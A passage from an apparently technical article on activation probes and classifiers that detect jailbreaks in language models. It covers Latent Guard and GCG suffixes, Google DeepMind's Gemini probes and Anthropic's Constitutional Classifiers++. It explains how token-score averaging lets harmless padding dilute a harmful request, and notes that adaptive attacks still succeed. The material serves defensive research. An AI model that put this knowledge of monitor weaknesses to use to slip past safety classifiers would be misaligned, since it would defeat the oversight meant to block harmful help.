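But Latent Guard may have detected the suffix rather than the harm. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, it flagged only 59.3% and 54.6% of the harmful queries that the models answered without an attack, but at least 91% of those with GCG suffixes. One explanation is that the two sets contain different requests, and those with suffixes may be more blatantly harmful. Another is that gibberish at the end of a prompt moves the hidden state towards the harmful centre regardless of the request.

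Its results on harmless queries don't settle this, because those queries have no suffixes. Testing harmless queries with the same suffixes would settle it. Their harmfulness scores also lack this test, which is part of the six-cell set of controls recommended earlier. If the detector flagged harmless queries with adversarial suffixes but not with random ones, it would be responding to something that the optimisation adds.

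The distinction may matter little to a company that only wants to block attacks, because ordinary users seldom end their messages in gibberish. But it matters a great deal for claims about whether the model still represents the query as harmful.

### Classifiers in deployed systems

Developers now use classifiers of this kind to monitor commercial models, and their results show how much a classifier's performance depends on which tokens it reads. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe work at Google DeepMind on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google put into user-facing versions of Gemini. Their tests included known jailbreaks, some with GCG-style suffixes, and harmless requests about computer security, which resemble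 attacks in topic.

A probe that reads a whole prompt gives every token a score and must combine the scores. One linear probe averaged them. Another took the highest value of a running average. The probe that the researchers selected uses small networks to score and weight the tokens, averages them within windows of ten, and takes the highest window. The table compares these with Gemini 2.5 Flash classifying the prompt as text:

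| | Linear, average | Linear, highest running average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attacks missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Harmless security requests flagged | 11.4% | 16.8% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

Averaging a probe's scores across tokens fails on jailbreaks because harmless-looking text can dilute the signal. If a 20-token request scores 3 per token and the 180 tokens around it score −1 each, the average is −0.6 and the probe misses the attack. The highest-scoring window still scores 3, but taking the maximum over windows makes false alarms more likely, since a single suspicious passage in a long harmless conversation can trigger the probe.

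The low miss rates are weak evidence about whether a suffix changes how the model represents a request. A suffix cannot alter the hidden states at the query's tokens, so every window inside the query scores the same with and without it. If one of those windows is enough to trigger the selected probe, adding a suffix does not prevent detection. The plots, by contrast, usually show only the hidden state at the last template token, which the suffix can change strongly.

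The selected probe flagged 91.4% of plain attacks but only 6.7% of the harmless security requests, which is good evidence that it detects more than the topic. There is no similar control for jailbreaks, because every prompt in that set contains a harmful request. Attackers can optimise inputs against such classifiers, and Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

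Anthropic's system reads the model's reply as well as the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained linear probes to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At each token t, the probe computes a score from the hidden states of all layers and averages it over the last 16 tokens:

zₜ = w · xₜ + b

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

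The average prevents one unusual token from triggering the probe. Training is harder than for a single prompt, because each label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin with many harmless tokens. The researchers therefore weighted the error at each token by

exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ).

If the average scores at three points are −4, −4 and 2, their weights are about 0.25%, 0.25% and 99.5%. Training therefore hardly penalises the probe for scoring the early tokens as harmless, provided it scores later ones as harmful.

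In tests with Claude Sonnet 4, about 1.4% of attacks got past a probe that used every layer. The test data came from people whose attempts were not in the training data, which tests transfer better than a random split does. Probes that used fewer layers did worse, so a plot of one layer probably leaves out information that helps detect harm.

The production version protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second classifier that processes the text, and the system combines the two scores. The researchers ran it on real traffic from December 2025 to January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which records a system's decisions without applying them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. In about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system, testers found one serious vulnerability and no attack that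 worked on all eight target questions. The 0.05% rate and the attack results describe the two classifiers together.

Probes that read both the prompt and the reply also give weak evidence about the hidden state just before the reply, which is the state most plots show. If a suffix makes a model comply, the reply contains harmful content, and the probe can detect it there even if it found nothing in the prompt.

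*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommended probes mainly because they take so little compute to run, and left open whether hidden states reveal anything that a text classifier would miss. Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence that they do. On jailbreak attempts, their probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a text classifier blocked more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. Part of the difference may come from how the classifiers were designed rather than from extra information in the hidden states. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, which suggests that it still relied partly on topic.
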